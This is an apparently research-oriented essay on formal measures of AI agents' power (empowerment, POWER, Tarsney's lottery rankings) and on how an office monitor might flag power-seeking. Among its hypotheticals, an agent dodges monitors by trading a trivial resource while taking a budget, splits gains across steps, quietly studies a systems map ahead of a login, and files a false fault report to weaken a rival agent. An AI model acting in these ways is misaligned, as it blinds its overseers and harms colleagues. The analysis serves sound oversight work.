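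Adding separate scores can also give a total that is too low. If the agent needs both a budget and a login to buy anything, each is worth 0 bits without the other. Together they might allow eight different results, or 3 bits.

Neither case violates the axiom, which applies only where the parts are independent. The formula still works when applied to money and access together. Measuring them separately and adding the results would be a mistake, one a company might make if its finance and security teams each produced a score.

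The link between money and access varies from place to place. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman report a field experiment in which donors got a hearing from congressional offices more readily than ordinary constituents, even though they were not known as large donors. However, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how municipalities in five American states handled public records requests and found no evidence of greater access for donors. Adding money and access together could therefore be a reasonable way to measure a donor's power in one setting but greatly overstate it in another.

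The 2025 paper has an example of modelling money and influence together. Each feature of the world is under the control of someone who will decide it by flipping a coin unless paid one unit of money. A goal requires some number of features to turn out a certain way. In the office, suppose three colleagues each control one decision and charge \$1,000, and there is one goal for each possible group of colleagues, making seven in all. If the exponent is 2, the agent's power is:

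| Money | Power | Added by the last \$1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| \$0 | −0.07 bits | |
| \$1,000 | 1.93 bits | 2.00 bits |
| \$2,000 | 2.64 bits | 0.71 bits |
| \$3,000 | 2.81 bits | 0.16 bits |

Heitzig and Potham also consider weighting the goals by how plausible they are. If a goal that needs $k$ colleagues gets a weight of $1/k$, the second \$1,000 adds only 0.43 bits. If it gets a weight of $2^k$, the second \$1,000 adds 1.07 bits. When they use the model to decide how an AI system should divide money between two people, an even split is best with equal weights and with either of these weightings, even though the value of \$1,000 in bits changes.

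### Possible goals and actual goals

Heitzig and Potham measure people's power by goals that people in general might have, rather than by each person's actual goals. They leave actual goals out because these change, behaviour doesn't reveal them uniquely, and any prediction of them will be uncertain. An AI system that relied on a mistaken model of someone's goals could do harm. A list of possible goals also requires no data about the individual.

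Another good reason comes from the concept of power itself. If a robot locks the door on someone who wants to stay at home, nothing they want becomes harder to get, but they have clearly lost power. If staying in and going out are equally weighted goals, the lock reduces their power from 1 bit to 0.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way, in which the AI system starts out ignorant of a person's goals and updates its beliefs as it observes them. The measure would then replace the plain sum with an average weighted by the current probability of each goal. A designer could move between an agent that only empowers people and an ordinary assistant by changing how quickly the system learns and forgets. But this brings back weights, and the measure gradually turns into one of how likely people are to get what they want. If the system is 95% sure that the person wants to stay at home, locking the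 door lowers their measured power by only 0.07 bits.

*A Fair Objective* warns that an AI system might end up with "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets, leading to "wishful thinking" about how much power people have. The 2025 version gave a similar warning, but only about models of the world. A system could, for example, list a thousand screen colours as separate goals and credit a person with almost 10 bits for being able to choose one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also note that a robot maximising this measure could game the choice of goals.

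A developer who wanted an agent to look weak could do the reverse and merge nine payments that the agent can make into a single goal, "manage the accounts". The agent's measured power over payments would fall from 3.17 bits to 0. Indifference to unreachable goals prevents developers from lowering the score by padding the list with impossible goals, but none of the axioms prevents splitting or merging goals.

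### From one person to many

To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham add further conditions, including that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one counts as an improvement. They arrive at

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the least powerful. If $\xi = 1$, taking away someone's last bit can't be made up for by any gain to one other person who also started with one bit. But it can be made up for if two such people each rise above two bits. If $\xi = 2$, no gains to three others are enough.

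This protection is strong but not absolute, and making it absolute has a drawback. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) shows that if a rule never lets tiny gains to many well-off people outweigh a much larger loss to the worst-off, and meets one further condition, it must always put the worst-off first, however small their gain and however many others lose. Adding up people's power has drawbacks too. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examined 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment had disempowered a bystander. Maximising the sum of both people's empowerment instead increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and made no significant difference to it in the rest, but the user earned less reward overall.

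How goals are listed also affects fairness when comparing people. Suppose Ann and Ben can each attain any one of four goals, but the list divides each of Ann's goals into four. Ann then appears to have 4 bits of power and Ben 2, so an AI system using this measure would give Ben priority, although they have equal power.

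## Ranking power without weights

Ann and Ben got different scores only because somebody had to decide how finely to list their goals. We can compare what agents can do without scoring them. One position clearly gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same options and at least one more. This comparison needs no weights because it never trades one option off against another, but it often gives no answer.

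### All the old options and a new one

Suppose the office agent can already pay suppliers, and then gets a login to a server without giving anything up. It can still do everything it could before and can also use the server, so it has more power, however little anyone thinks the server matters. In mathematical terms, its old set of options is a subset of the new one.

Inclusion rarely settles a choice between money and contacts. Suppose the budget lets the agent rent a machine or hire a contractor, and the administrator's goodwill lets it use a restricted account. Neither set of options includes the other, and a larger budget wouldn't change this unless it could buy access to the account. Trades cause the same problem, since an agent that spends \$10 on coffee for a new friend gains a contact but loses the other things it could have bought.

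In a rough calculation, the chance that inclusion can rank two resources falls quickly as the number of possible outcomes grows. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each resource makes each of $n$ outcomes possible. The chance that one resource's set of outcomes includes the other's is then $2(3/4)^n - (1/2)^n$, which is about 11% for ten outcomes and 0.6% for twenty.

The level of detail still matters, though less than for the other measures. If descriptions of outcomes include their history, an agent that has taken over a budget can no longer bring about "the supplier gets paid by an agent that never took over a budget", so taking the budget no longer only adds options. Finer descriptions can remove a ranking in this way, but they can't reverse it, because a reversal would require the agent with fewer options to bring about some version of an outcome that it can't bring about at all.

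### Counting options

Counting the options always gives an answer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived this rule from three conditions:

1. Any two sets with a single option each give the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. Two options give more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

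These conditions lead to ranking sets by the number of options they contain. Suppose the office agent might pay a supplier, hire a contractor, restart a server or open an account. By the first condition, {pay} ties with {restart}, and adding "hire" to both gives a tie between {pay, hire} and {restart, hire}. Likewise, {hire} ties with {open}, and adding "restart" to both gives a tie between {restart, hire} and {restart, open}. So {pay, hire} ties with {restart, open}, and repeating these steps shows that any two sets of the same size tie. The second condition ranks {pay, hire} above {pay}, and the third preserves that ranking when the same options are added to both sets. A larger set therefore always ranks above a smaller one.

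The first condition implicitly sets the exchange rate by making all options worth the same. Empowerment without noise ranks agents in the same order, because $\log_2 k$ rises with $k$.

Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle". According to *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004), they regarded their proof as a kind of impossibility result, showing that at least one of the conditions had to be dropped. In their example, having only a train offers as much freedom as having only a blue car, so adding a red car to both means that a train and a red car offer no more freedom than a blue car and a red car. In the office, control of the payroll and server 4 would likewise give an agent no more power than control of servers 3 and 4.

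Pattanaik and Xu blamed the third condition, which ignores how similar the new option is to the old ones. Amartya Sen blamed the neglect of preferences. He thought it absurd to say that someone who may only hop home on one leg has as much freedom as someone who may only walk. Van Hees replied that preferences affect the value of freedom, not its amount. Even if he is right, anyone monitoring an agent also needs to know how much harm its options could do.

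### Measuring how different the options are

Several writers tried to fix the problems with counting options by measuring their diversity. One proposal measures a set's diversity by the greatest distance between any two of its options. Van Hees objects that people who may express only the most extreme political opinions would then have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express everything in between, and more than people who may say anything except what is on the far right.

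Pattanaik and Xu later suggested sorting similar options into groups and counting the groups. The two cars would count once, but the count wouldn't reflect how much the groups differ, so a blue train and a red bus would offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

Van Hees tried to use degrees of difference between options. He kept the condition that all sets with one option tie, but changed the condition about adding options. The distance from an option to a set is the distance to the set's nearest member. If two sets tie, adding the same new option to both should put the set further from it ahead. If one set is ahead, it should stay ahead when the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set.

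These conditions contradict each other with only four options. For example, the options might be permissions to pay exactly \$1,000, \$2,000, \$3,000 or \$4,000, written as 1 to 4. The sets {1} and {4} tie. Option 3 is farther from 1 than from 4, so adding it to both sets makes {1, 3} rank above {3, 4}. Option 2 is equally far from both of these larger sets, so adding it keeps the order, and {1, 2, 3} ranks above {2, 3, 4}. If we add 2 first instead, {2, 4} ranks above {1, 2} because 2 is farther from 4 than from 1. Adding 3 to both then makes {2, 3, 4} rank above {1, 2, 3}, which reverses the earlier result.

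Measuring distance to the furthest member also leads to a contradiction. Van Hees suggests that both versions fail because each uses the distance to only one member of the set. His results don't rule out every measure of diversity, and he mentions approaches that avoid the problem. But any measure based on distances between unlike options needs someone to supply those distances, as the clone-robust weights did.

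### Menus that depend on other people

Basteck and Lojkine (2026), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, derive similarity from preferences instead. They count two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference that person might have. The red and blue cars count as one if nobody could care about the colour, but as two if some possible preference favours red even slightly.

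They apply this to mechanisms, which are rules that turn people's reported preferences into an outcome, and consider only those in which nobody gains by lying. A person's menu is the set of outcomes they could get by changing their own report while everyone else's stays fixed. In a yes-or-no majority vote among three people, a person's menu has two outcomes if the other two disagree and one if they agree. If the others vote by tossing coins, the menu's average size is 1.5. In any yes-or-no vote, the average size is 1 plus the person's probability of casting the deciding vote. The standard indices of voting power measure this probability.

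Menus can also measure power over others. Suppose the office agent picks one of three machines, and then two colleagues pick in turn. Both colleagues like machine A best and C least. The agent can choose among three machines for itself, and its choice leaves the colleagues with B and C, A and C, or A and B. With three possible outcomes in each case, it has as much power over the pair as over its own result by this count. It has less power over either colleague alone, since the first to pick can end up only with A or B, and the second only with B or C. A company may well care more about the agent's power over its colleagues than about which machine the agent gets.

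Basteck and Lojkine also show when the number of options is a good guide to how well someone will do. If every preference order over $n$ outcomes is equally likely, a person who can choose from $m$ of them gets their favourite with probability $m/n$, and having more options also makes them more likely to get one of their top two, top three and so on. But rank doesn't measure how much better the favourite is than the other outcomes. The tenth option raises the chance of getting the favourite as much as the second does, whereas under uniform rewards it added only about an eighteenth as much POWER.

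### The complete ranking closest to inclusion

Another defence of counting is that it is the single closest complete ranking to inclusion, which is incomplete. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2023) proves this using a distance based on shortlists. For every possible shortlist, each ranking picks out the items that nothing else on the list beats. The distance between two rankings is the number of items picked out by one but not the other, added up over all shortlists.

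The smallest interesting case has two possible resources, a budget and a login. An agent can have neither, one or both. Inclusion ranks both at the top and neither at the bottom, but doesn't rank the budget against the login. Counting ties the budget and the login. The two rankings leave the same items unbeaten on every shortlist, so the distance between them is zero. Ranking the budget above the login would mean the login is no longer unbeaten on two shortlists (the pair, and the pair with "neither" added), for a distance of 2.

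The result depends on treating a tie the same as the absence of a ranking. An older distance counts the pairwise claims on which two rankings disagree. A tie adds two claims to the inclusion ranking, that the budget is at least as good as the login and the reverse, while a strict ranking adds only one. By that distance, ranking either resource above the other is closer to inclusion than counting is, and the two strict rankings are equally close. The small-improvement argument depended on the same difference between tied and unranked. Nishimura and Ok say that their theorem is not an argument for using counting in practice, especially if there are reasons to think some options matter more than others.

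They also apply their method to dominance on a grid. If an agent's money and contacts each have a level from 1 to 5, the closest complete ranking is by the sum of the two levels. The spacing of the levels already sets the exchange rate between money and contacts, as the ranges did in the composite index, so this result is not an argument for equal weights.

The closest ranking for knowledge counts the groups of situations an agent can tell apart. By this ranking, an agent that can sort the company's servers into five groups knows more than one that can sort them into four, even if only the second can pick out the server that runs the payroll.

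### From options to lotteries

Most of an agent's options have some chance of failing. Tarsney allows for this by comparing sets of lotteries, where a lottery gives the probability of each final outcome. An agent faces a tree of choices and chance events, and each strategy it could follow leads to one lottery. The agent has more power when it can choose from more lotteries, in some suitable sense of "more".

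Suppose the company will appoint one of four candidates as head of IT, and each has a 1/4 chance. The office agent could spend money on a campaign for any one of them, which would raise that candidate's chance to 1/2 and leave the others with 1/6 each. Or it could ask the administrator, who sits on the panel, to strike any one candidate from the list, leaving the others with 1/3 each.

Tarsney wants to know which positions an agent would choose if we knew almost nothing about its goals. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, with utilities between 0 and 1 drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of different outcomes makes no difference to how likely they are, the distribution rules out no range of utilities, and the agent has no chance of caring equally about every outcome. He then proves how such an agent behaves under four definitions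 of power:

| Position X gives more power than Y if | A random agent |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and more (inclusion) | is more likely to choose X |
| Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's set (interiority) | chooses X with probability 1 |
| X offers every lottery in a relabelled copy of Y's set, and more | is at least as likely to choose X |
| A relabelled copy of Y's set lies strictly inside X's | is more likely to choose X |

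"Strictly inside" means that, starting from any of Y's lotteries, an agent at X could move a little probability from any outcome to any other. The lottery an agent faces with no influence is strictly inside both the set available through the campaign and the set available through the strike. An agent with any preference among the candidates would therefore prefer either the campaign or the strike to leaving the appointment to chance. Inclusion alone doesn't guarantee such a preference, because the agent may not want any of the added lotteries.

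The first two definitions can't rank resources that lead to different outcomes, even when the comparison is very lopsided. The last two can, because they treat paying a supplier as a relabelled version of opening an account, much as Turner and colleagues' theorem does.

However, relabelling also weakens the prediction. Suppose position Y gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while position X offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the names of the first two outcomes turns Y's lottery into X's first, so X gives more power by the third definition. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second will choose Y, and an agent with the opposite preference will choose X. The two preferences are equally likely, and X's extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have chosen X without it, so X is no more likely to be chosen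 than Y.

### What an agent would risk for more power

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, complains that if power just means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is uninteresting that power is useful. Tarsney answers that his results also imply that agents will sometimes give something up to gain power. An agent that wants only one of the four candidates has a 1/4 chance of success without influence and 1/2 with the campaign money. If trying to get the money carried a chance $p$ of ending with a candidate it didn't want, the agent would still try as long as $(1-p)/2 > 1/4$, or $p$ was below 50%. For an agent content with all but one candidate, the money would raise the chance of success from 3/4 to 5/6, so that agent would try only if $p$ was below 10%.

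Gaining information also widens the set of lotteries. The office agent didn't know which command opened which server. Once it has the map, it can open either one for sure, or toss a coin to get its old lottery back. An agent can always ignore what it has learned and act as it would have before, so free information never removes a lottery. This is close to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. But if drawing the map costs \$2,000 or takes a day's work, the agent loses some lotteries and gains others, so inclusion can no longer rank the two sets.

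Tarsney treats survival similarly, since an agent that stays on can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it were off. More money, energy or computing power might add to the lotteries available to an agent without removing any, if it helped with every goal. He admits that this is an idealisation and that nearly all real choices involve trade-offs.

Thorstad points out that an agent may be unwilling to do what it takes to get a resource, even if the resource would help with its goals. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Tarsney leaves such aversions out of his model. He suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should think the agent no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. That seems right for someone who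 knows nothing, but a developer who has trained an agent to respect other people's budgets knows something about its preferences.

### Why no ranking can cover every case

The campaign and the strike show why Tarsney's relations leave gaps that no cleverer definition could fill. Consider two kinds of agent. One is content with any candidate except one, and the other is content with only one. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, they value the two kinds of influence as follows:

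| | Strike one candidate | Promote one candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Content with all but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Content with only one | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose that under a complete ranking, a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower, whatever distribution its utilities come from. One distribution gives 99% probability to agents that are content with all but one candidate, with each candidate equally likely to be the exception, and spreads the other 1% evenly over all possible utilities. This distribution meets Tarsney's three conditions, and the agent chooses to strike at least 99% of the time. Because the ranking is complete, it must therefore put striking above promoting. But if the 99% goes to agents content with only one candidate, the agent nearly always chooses to promote, so the ranking must also put promoting above striking. It can't do both, so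 no such ranking exists.

Complete measures of power exist, but they can't predict both cases. Tarsney considers one that takes every set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give it, and averages the results. Striking and promoting both score 31/48, or about 0.65. They also tie, at 0.6 each, when the measure averages over uniform rewards, as POWER can. If the campaign raised its candidate's chance to 0.51 instead of 0.5, promoting would score higher on both measures, but agents content with all but one candidate would still much prefer to strike.

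The proof depends on the difference between preventing a bad outcome and securing a good one, not on money and friendship being different kinds of thing. The argument would be the same if the administrator could promote a candidate and the money could get one struck off. A single friend on the panel might even offer a choice between the two. Different kinds of resource often differ in this way, since a friend may be able to block a decision that money can only influence. But they don't have to, and if the budget could buy everything the goodwill provides and more, inclusion would rank the budget higher.

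The result still allows comparisons once someone has chosen the goals. If a fraction $q$ of the possible agents are content with every candidate except one, and the rest are content with only one, striking a candidate is worth more on average when $q$ is above one half. The theorem rules out a ranking that is complete, independent of such choices, and still a reliable guide to what agents will do.

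### Near-absolute power

An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so it can also get any lottery by randomising. Its set of available lotteries therefore includes every other set, and no agent could do better with a different one. No agent will have absolute power in practice, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

Suppose the office agent could give any candidate a 97% chance, leaving 1% for each of the others. An agent that would accept only one candidate would get 0.97, far more than from striking or promoting. An agent that would accept all but one would get 0.99, slightly less than the 1 it gets by striking the candidate it doesn't want. Inclusion still doesn't rank near-absolute power above the strike, because only the strike rules a candidate out completely. But no agent could lose more than 0.03 by choosing near-absolute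 power, and many would gain a lot.

Once an agent has extreme power, it hardly matters whether that power came from money, friends or control of the company's machines. Exchange rates between these resources therefore matter much less. They still matter for ordinary acts in an office, and Tarsney expects his results to predict less in a world where many powerful parties keep one another in check.

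Absolute power in this sense need not take anything away from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would go along with any topping another suggested, so they all have absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't defer, a person has the power to get a result only if the others can't prevent it.

### Acting on a partial ranking

A monitor needs a policy for cases that the ranking doesn't settle. The most lenient policy is to flag only dominant gains, in which the agent gains some resource and loses none. This avoids disputed exchange rates, but an agent can easily evade it by giving up something minor, such as its canteen card, in the same step as it takes over the whole budget.

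The most cautious policy is to flag every act that isn't clearly harmless, which means any act that increases the agent's holdings of any resource. This catches the canteen trick, but it also flags ordinary acts such as buying a stapler or earning a supplier's goodwill by being polite.

A third policy is to report the exchange rates at which an act would count as power-seeking. Suppose the monitor looks only at money and contacts, and flags a net gain worth more than \$5,000:

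| Act | Money | Contacts | Dominant gain? | Clearly harmless? | Flagged if a contact is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over a small budget | +\$6,000 | 0 | yes | no | any amount |
| Throws a staff party | −\$10,000 | +4 | no | no | more than \$3,750 |
| Hires a contractor, who becomes a friend | −\$500 | +1 | no | no | more than \$5,500 |
| Reports two colleagues and gets their budgets | +\$8,000 | −2 | no | no | less than \$1,500 |
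| Returns money and annoys a colleague | −\$2,000 | −1 | no | yes | no amount |

The company may not need to know exactly what a contact is worth. If its managers agree that the value is between \$2,000 and \$5,000, they can flag the small budget and pass everything else except the party. That leaves only the party to decide, and they can look into what the four new friends might do for the agent. Philosophers may disagree about whether the agent's power after the party is on a par with its power before or unranked against it, but the managers would have the same decision to make either way.

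Sequences of acts are harder to handle. Suppose the agent spends \$10,000 on the party, and later uses up all four friendships to gain control of \$30,000. Neither step is a dominant gain, but together they leave the agent \$20,000 richer with as many contacts as before. A monitor with a single exchange rate would flag the party if that rate values a contact at more than \$3,750, and the second step if it values a contact at less than \$6,250, so it would flag at least one step at any rate. A monitor that flags an act only if it qualifies at every rate from \$3,000 to \$7,000 would flag neither. This second monitor could catch the agent by also comparing the agent's holdings with those at the start of the month, since the overall change is a gain at every rate.

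## Which behaviours each measure flags as power-seeking

An exchange rate between money and contacts is only one of the choices behind a measure of power. To compare the others, suppose the office agent might pursue any of six goals:

1. recover a deleted file
2. open a new account
3. get a system change approved
4. sign up a new supplier
5. run a large forecast overnight
6. keep a program running all month

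If the agent does nothing, it has a 20% chance of attaining whichever goal it pursues. It could instead acquire one of four resources. A budget would help equally with all six goals. A map of the company's systems would also help equally with all six, but less than the budget would. The administrator's goodwill would help only with the first three. Taking over a powerful machine would guarantee that the agent attains the last two, but the managers who approve system changes and new suppliers would then refuse to deal with it.

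| Chance of attaining goal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Budget | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Goodwill | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Knowledge | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Machine | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Scoring the four acquisitions

Suppose the company has time to investigate only two of these acts, and picks the two with the highest scores:

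| Rule | Nothing | Budget | Goodwill | Knowledge | Machine | Investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | budget, goodwill |
| Sum of squares | 0.24 | 1.82 | 2.04 | 1.22 | 2.08 | machine, goodwill |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 | budget, knowledge |
| Goals at 0.75 or more | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | goodwill, machine |
| All changes | 0 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 | budget, machine |
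| Losses only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | machine |

The mean is a simple version of POWER, with six equally likely goals, a reward of 1 for success and no discounting. The sum of squares is the capability-based measure with an exponent of 2, before taking the logarithm. The last two rows are attainable utility preservation (AUP) without its divisor and the version that penalises only losses. Empowerment isn't in the table because it can't be calculated from these chances.

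The machine comes last by the mean and first by the sum of squares because squaring shrinks the contribution of uncertain goals. A sure goal still contributes 1, while a goal with a 55% chance contributes only about 0.3. The machine's two sure goals therefore add up to more than the budget's six. The machine leads only when the exponent is above about 1.92. Goodwill leads between about 1.56 and 1.92, and the budget leads below that. The axioms behind the measure are compatible with all three results.

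The minimum depends only on the goal the agent is least able to achieve. Goodwill leaves three goals unchanged, so it scores the same as doing nothing. The machine scores lower because it makes two goals impossible. The minimum would suit a company that worried only about agents able to do everything, but an agent could gain complete control of five goals without changing its score.

When the company counts goals, the budget drops from first place to a score of zero, because 55% is below the 75% cut-off every time. The cut-off could easily have been different. At 50%, the budget would score 6, goodwill 3 and the machine 2. At 90%, only the machine would score above zero.

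Counting all changes moves the machine from last place to second, because its two losses add 0.4 to the score instead of reducing it. If only gains counted, the machine would score 1.6 and fall behind goodwill. Under a rule that counts only losses, the machine is the only act with a nonzero score, so a company using that rule would investigate it for harming the agent's own prospects and ignore everything the agent gained.

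Dominance ranks the budget above knowledge, because the budget gives a better chance at every goal, and leaves every other pair of acquisitions unranked. The budget, goodwill and knowledge all dominate doing nothing, but the machine doesn't, because it spoils two goals. A monitor that flagged only dominant gains would therefore flag the agent for reading a map but not for taking over a machine, which is probably the act that would worry the company most.

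### Changing the weight of two goals

The mean gives goals 5 and 6 a third of the weight between them. Let $w$ be their joint weight, and let the other four goals share the rest equally. The scores are then

$$\text{budget: } 0.55, \qquad \text{goodwill: } 0.65 - 0.45w, \qquad \text{machine: } 0.1 + 0.9w.$$

Goodwill leads if $w$ is below 2/9, the budget leads between 2/9 and 1/2, and the machine leads above 1/2. Knowledge scores 0.45 at any weight, and it can never lead because the budget dominates it.

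A monitor that flagged any rise of more than 0.25 above doing nothing would flag the budget at any value of $w$. It would flag goodwill only if $w$ was below 4/9 (about 0.44), and the machine only if $w$ was above 7/18 (about 0.39). It would flag all three if $w$ was between 7/18 and 4/9.

As with the value of a contact, the company's managers may need only a range for the two computing goals' share of the weight. If they agree that it is between 25% and 40%, the budget ranks first and goodwill second. If some managers would give those goals 20% and others 60%, any of the three acts could rank first, and the managers have to discuss how much damage an agent could do with a program that runs all month.

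Splitting goals also changes the weights. If someone lists goals 5 and 6 separately for each of three data centres and weights every goal equally, $w$ rises to 0.6 and the machine leads.

### Learning that changes nothing yet

In the office case, the map raised the agent's chances immediately. Suppose instead that the agent studies the map before it has a login. Its chances of attaining the six goals this week stay at 20%, so every rule in the table scores the studying as zero or leaves the score unchanged. A month later, the company gives the agent a login for a routine report. The login alone would have raised each chance to 25%, but with the map it raises each to 45%. The monitor then records a jump of 0.25 in the mean and attributes it to the company's decision, although four fifths of the jump depends on what the agent learned a month earlier.

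Comparing sets of options doesn't solve this, because free information never removes an option but may not add one either. Tarsney treats improvements to an agent's reasoning like free information, since they let it learn more from evidence it already has. An agent could therefore prepare for a login it didn't yet have by rereading its old files, and a monitor would see no new document or permission.

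A measure that looks further ahead can give the map option value before the agent can use it. If the agent has a probability $p$ of getting a login next month, the map raises its expected chance at each goal by $0.2p$. A monitor that flagged increases above 0.05 would flag the studying only if $p$ was more than 25%. But to calculate the map's option value, the company has to predict its own decisions about logins.

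Counting every permission an agent might ever get would flag too much, because nearly anything it reads could become useful under one of them. A sensible compromise is to score what the agent knows against the permissions it is likely to get soon, and to rescore it before granting each one. The company would then discover that a login it normally treats as routine would give this agent unusual power because of what the agent already knows.

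### Giving up an option to win trust

An agent can sometimes get more of what it wants by removing one of its own options. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, analyses a small game in which this happens. To put it in the office, suppose the agent runs its jobs on either an old server or a new one, and the administrator has time to maintain only one of them. The administrator gets credit only for maintaining the server the agent uses. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff and the second is the administrator's:

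| | Administrator maintains old | Administrator maintains new |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses old | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Agent uses new | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The agent does better on the old server whatever the administrator does. The administrator can work this out, so they maintain the old server and both get 1. But if the agent permanently deletes its access to the old server, the administrator switches to the new one and the agent gets 2. Promising to use the new server wouldn't work, because the agent would still gain by breaking the promise.

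The agent can do better still by binding itself only partly. Suppose it lets a device choose the server, the device picks the old one 49% of the time, and the administrator can check the device. Maintaining the new server is still slightly better for the administrator, and the agent's average payoff is $0.49 \times 3 + 0.51 \times 2 = 2.49$, which approaches 2.5 as the probability of picking the old server rises toward 50%.

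In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls first having this idea, that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength", as a graduate student reading reviews of a book on game theory. He says he then saw it confirmed repeatedly during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

How a measure scores a commitment depends on whether it predicts other people's reactions. Return to the six goals, and suppose the agent permanently gives up running large programs, so its chances for goals 5 and 6 fall to zero. The administrator had been worried about exactly this and now trusts the agent, which raises its chances for the first three goals to 80%. The table compares a model that includes this reaction with one that leaves it out:

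| Rule | Does nothing | Commitment, no reaction | Commitment, with reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Sum of squares | 0.24 | 0.16 | 1.96 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Goals at 0.75 or more | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All changes | 0 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Losses only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Without the reaction, the agent seems to have given up power, and doing nothing dominates the commitment. With the reaction, the commitment changes more than any of the four acquisitions did, so a monitor that counted all changes would rank it first.

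It isn't obvious that the company should object, because the agent gained influence over the administrator by giving up an ability that the company had reason to fear. The weighted mean counts the commitment as a gain in power as long as goals 5 and 6 have less than about 69% of the weight. A company that cared almost only about unsupervised programs could reasonably count it as a loss of power.

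Commitments can also give power to the people who deal with an agent. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham prove that, under certain assumptions, an AI system maximising their measure of human power would commit in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway. People who know what the system will do can plan better, so they are more likely to attain their goals. A system maximising people's empowerment in bits would have no reason to commit, because that measure does not depend on what people believe.

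### Weakening a rival

Suppose a second agent in the office has a 50% chance of achieving each of its goals. The first agent reports a fault that doesn't exist, the company suspends the second agent's login, and the second agent's chances fall to 10%. The first agent's chances stay at 20%. Every rule so far scores this the same as doing nothing, because each measures only what the agent itself can attain.

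Relative measures do register it. One takes the agent's mean chance minus the rival's, and another takes the agent's share of the two combined:

| Act | Agent | Rival | Lead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 29% |
| Takes the budget | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 | 52% |
| Weakens the rival | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 | 67% |

The false report is more power-seeking than taking the budget by both relative measures. But the two measures can rank actions differently. If the report had lowered the rival's chances only to 17%, the agent's lead would have been 0.03 and its share 54%. Taking the budget would then have ranked higher by lead, though the false report would still have ranked higher by share.

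Relative measures can also miss changes that matter to everyone else. If both agents doubled their chances, to 40% and 100%, the first agent's share would still be 29%, even though the two together could do far more to the company's staff. *A Fair Objective* describes a related case in which an AI system does research for people and tells them everything it finds, some of which only the system can understand. People gain some power, but the system gains more. Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether this is a problem if people end up with more power than before.

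### POWER with several agents

Another approach is to ask whether weakening the rival makes the agent's goals easier to achieve. The answer depends on what the rival would otherwise do, which single-agent POWER leaves out.

A simple extension holds everyone else's behaviour fixed and averages the best results the agent could get for its various goals. For example, suppose two agents compete for one server, and each books it for nine or ten o'clock. The first agent gets the server if they choose the same time, and otherwise the rival does. If the rival always books nine o'clock, the first agent can always win, so its power is 1. If the rival starts tossing a coin, the first agent's power falls to 1/2. Forcing the rival to book nine o'clock again would double the first agent's power, so this measure would flag this as power-seeking. The false report would still score zero if the rival's work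 never affected the first agent's.

These scores don't add up to a fixed total. If both agents always book nine o'clock, the first agent can win by continuing to book nine, and the rival can win by switching to ten. Each agent therefore has a power of 1, even though there is only one server.

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, use a different extension, meant to represent a person facing an AI system that learns much faster. They train a simulated human for each of many randomly drawn goals, freeze what it has learned, and then train an AI agent against the frozen human. For each of the two, POWER is

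$$\text{POWER}_i(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_i(s,\gamma) - R_i(s)\right],$$

where $V_i$ is the discounted reward that $i$ collects when both follow their learned policies, and the average runs over pairs of goals. The AI's policy is the best response to the human's. The human's is only the one it learned before the AI started pursuing goals of its own, so its POWER records how well old habits work in a world that now contains the AI.

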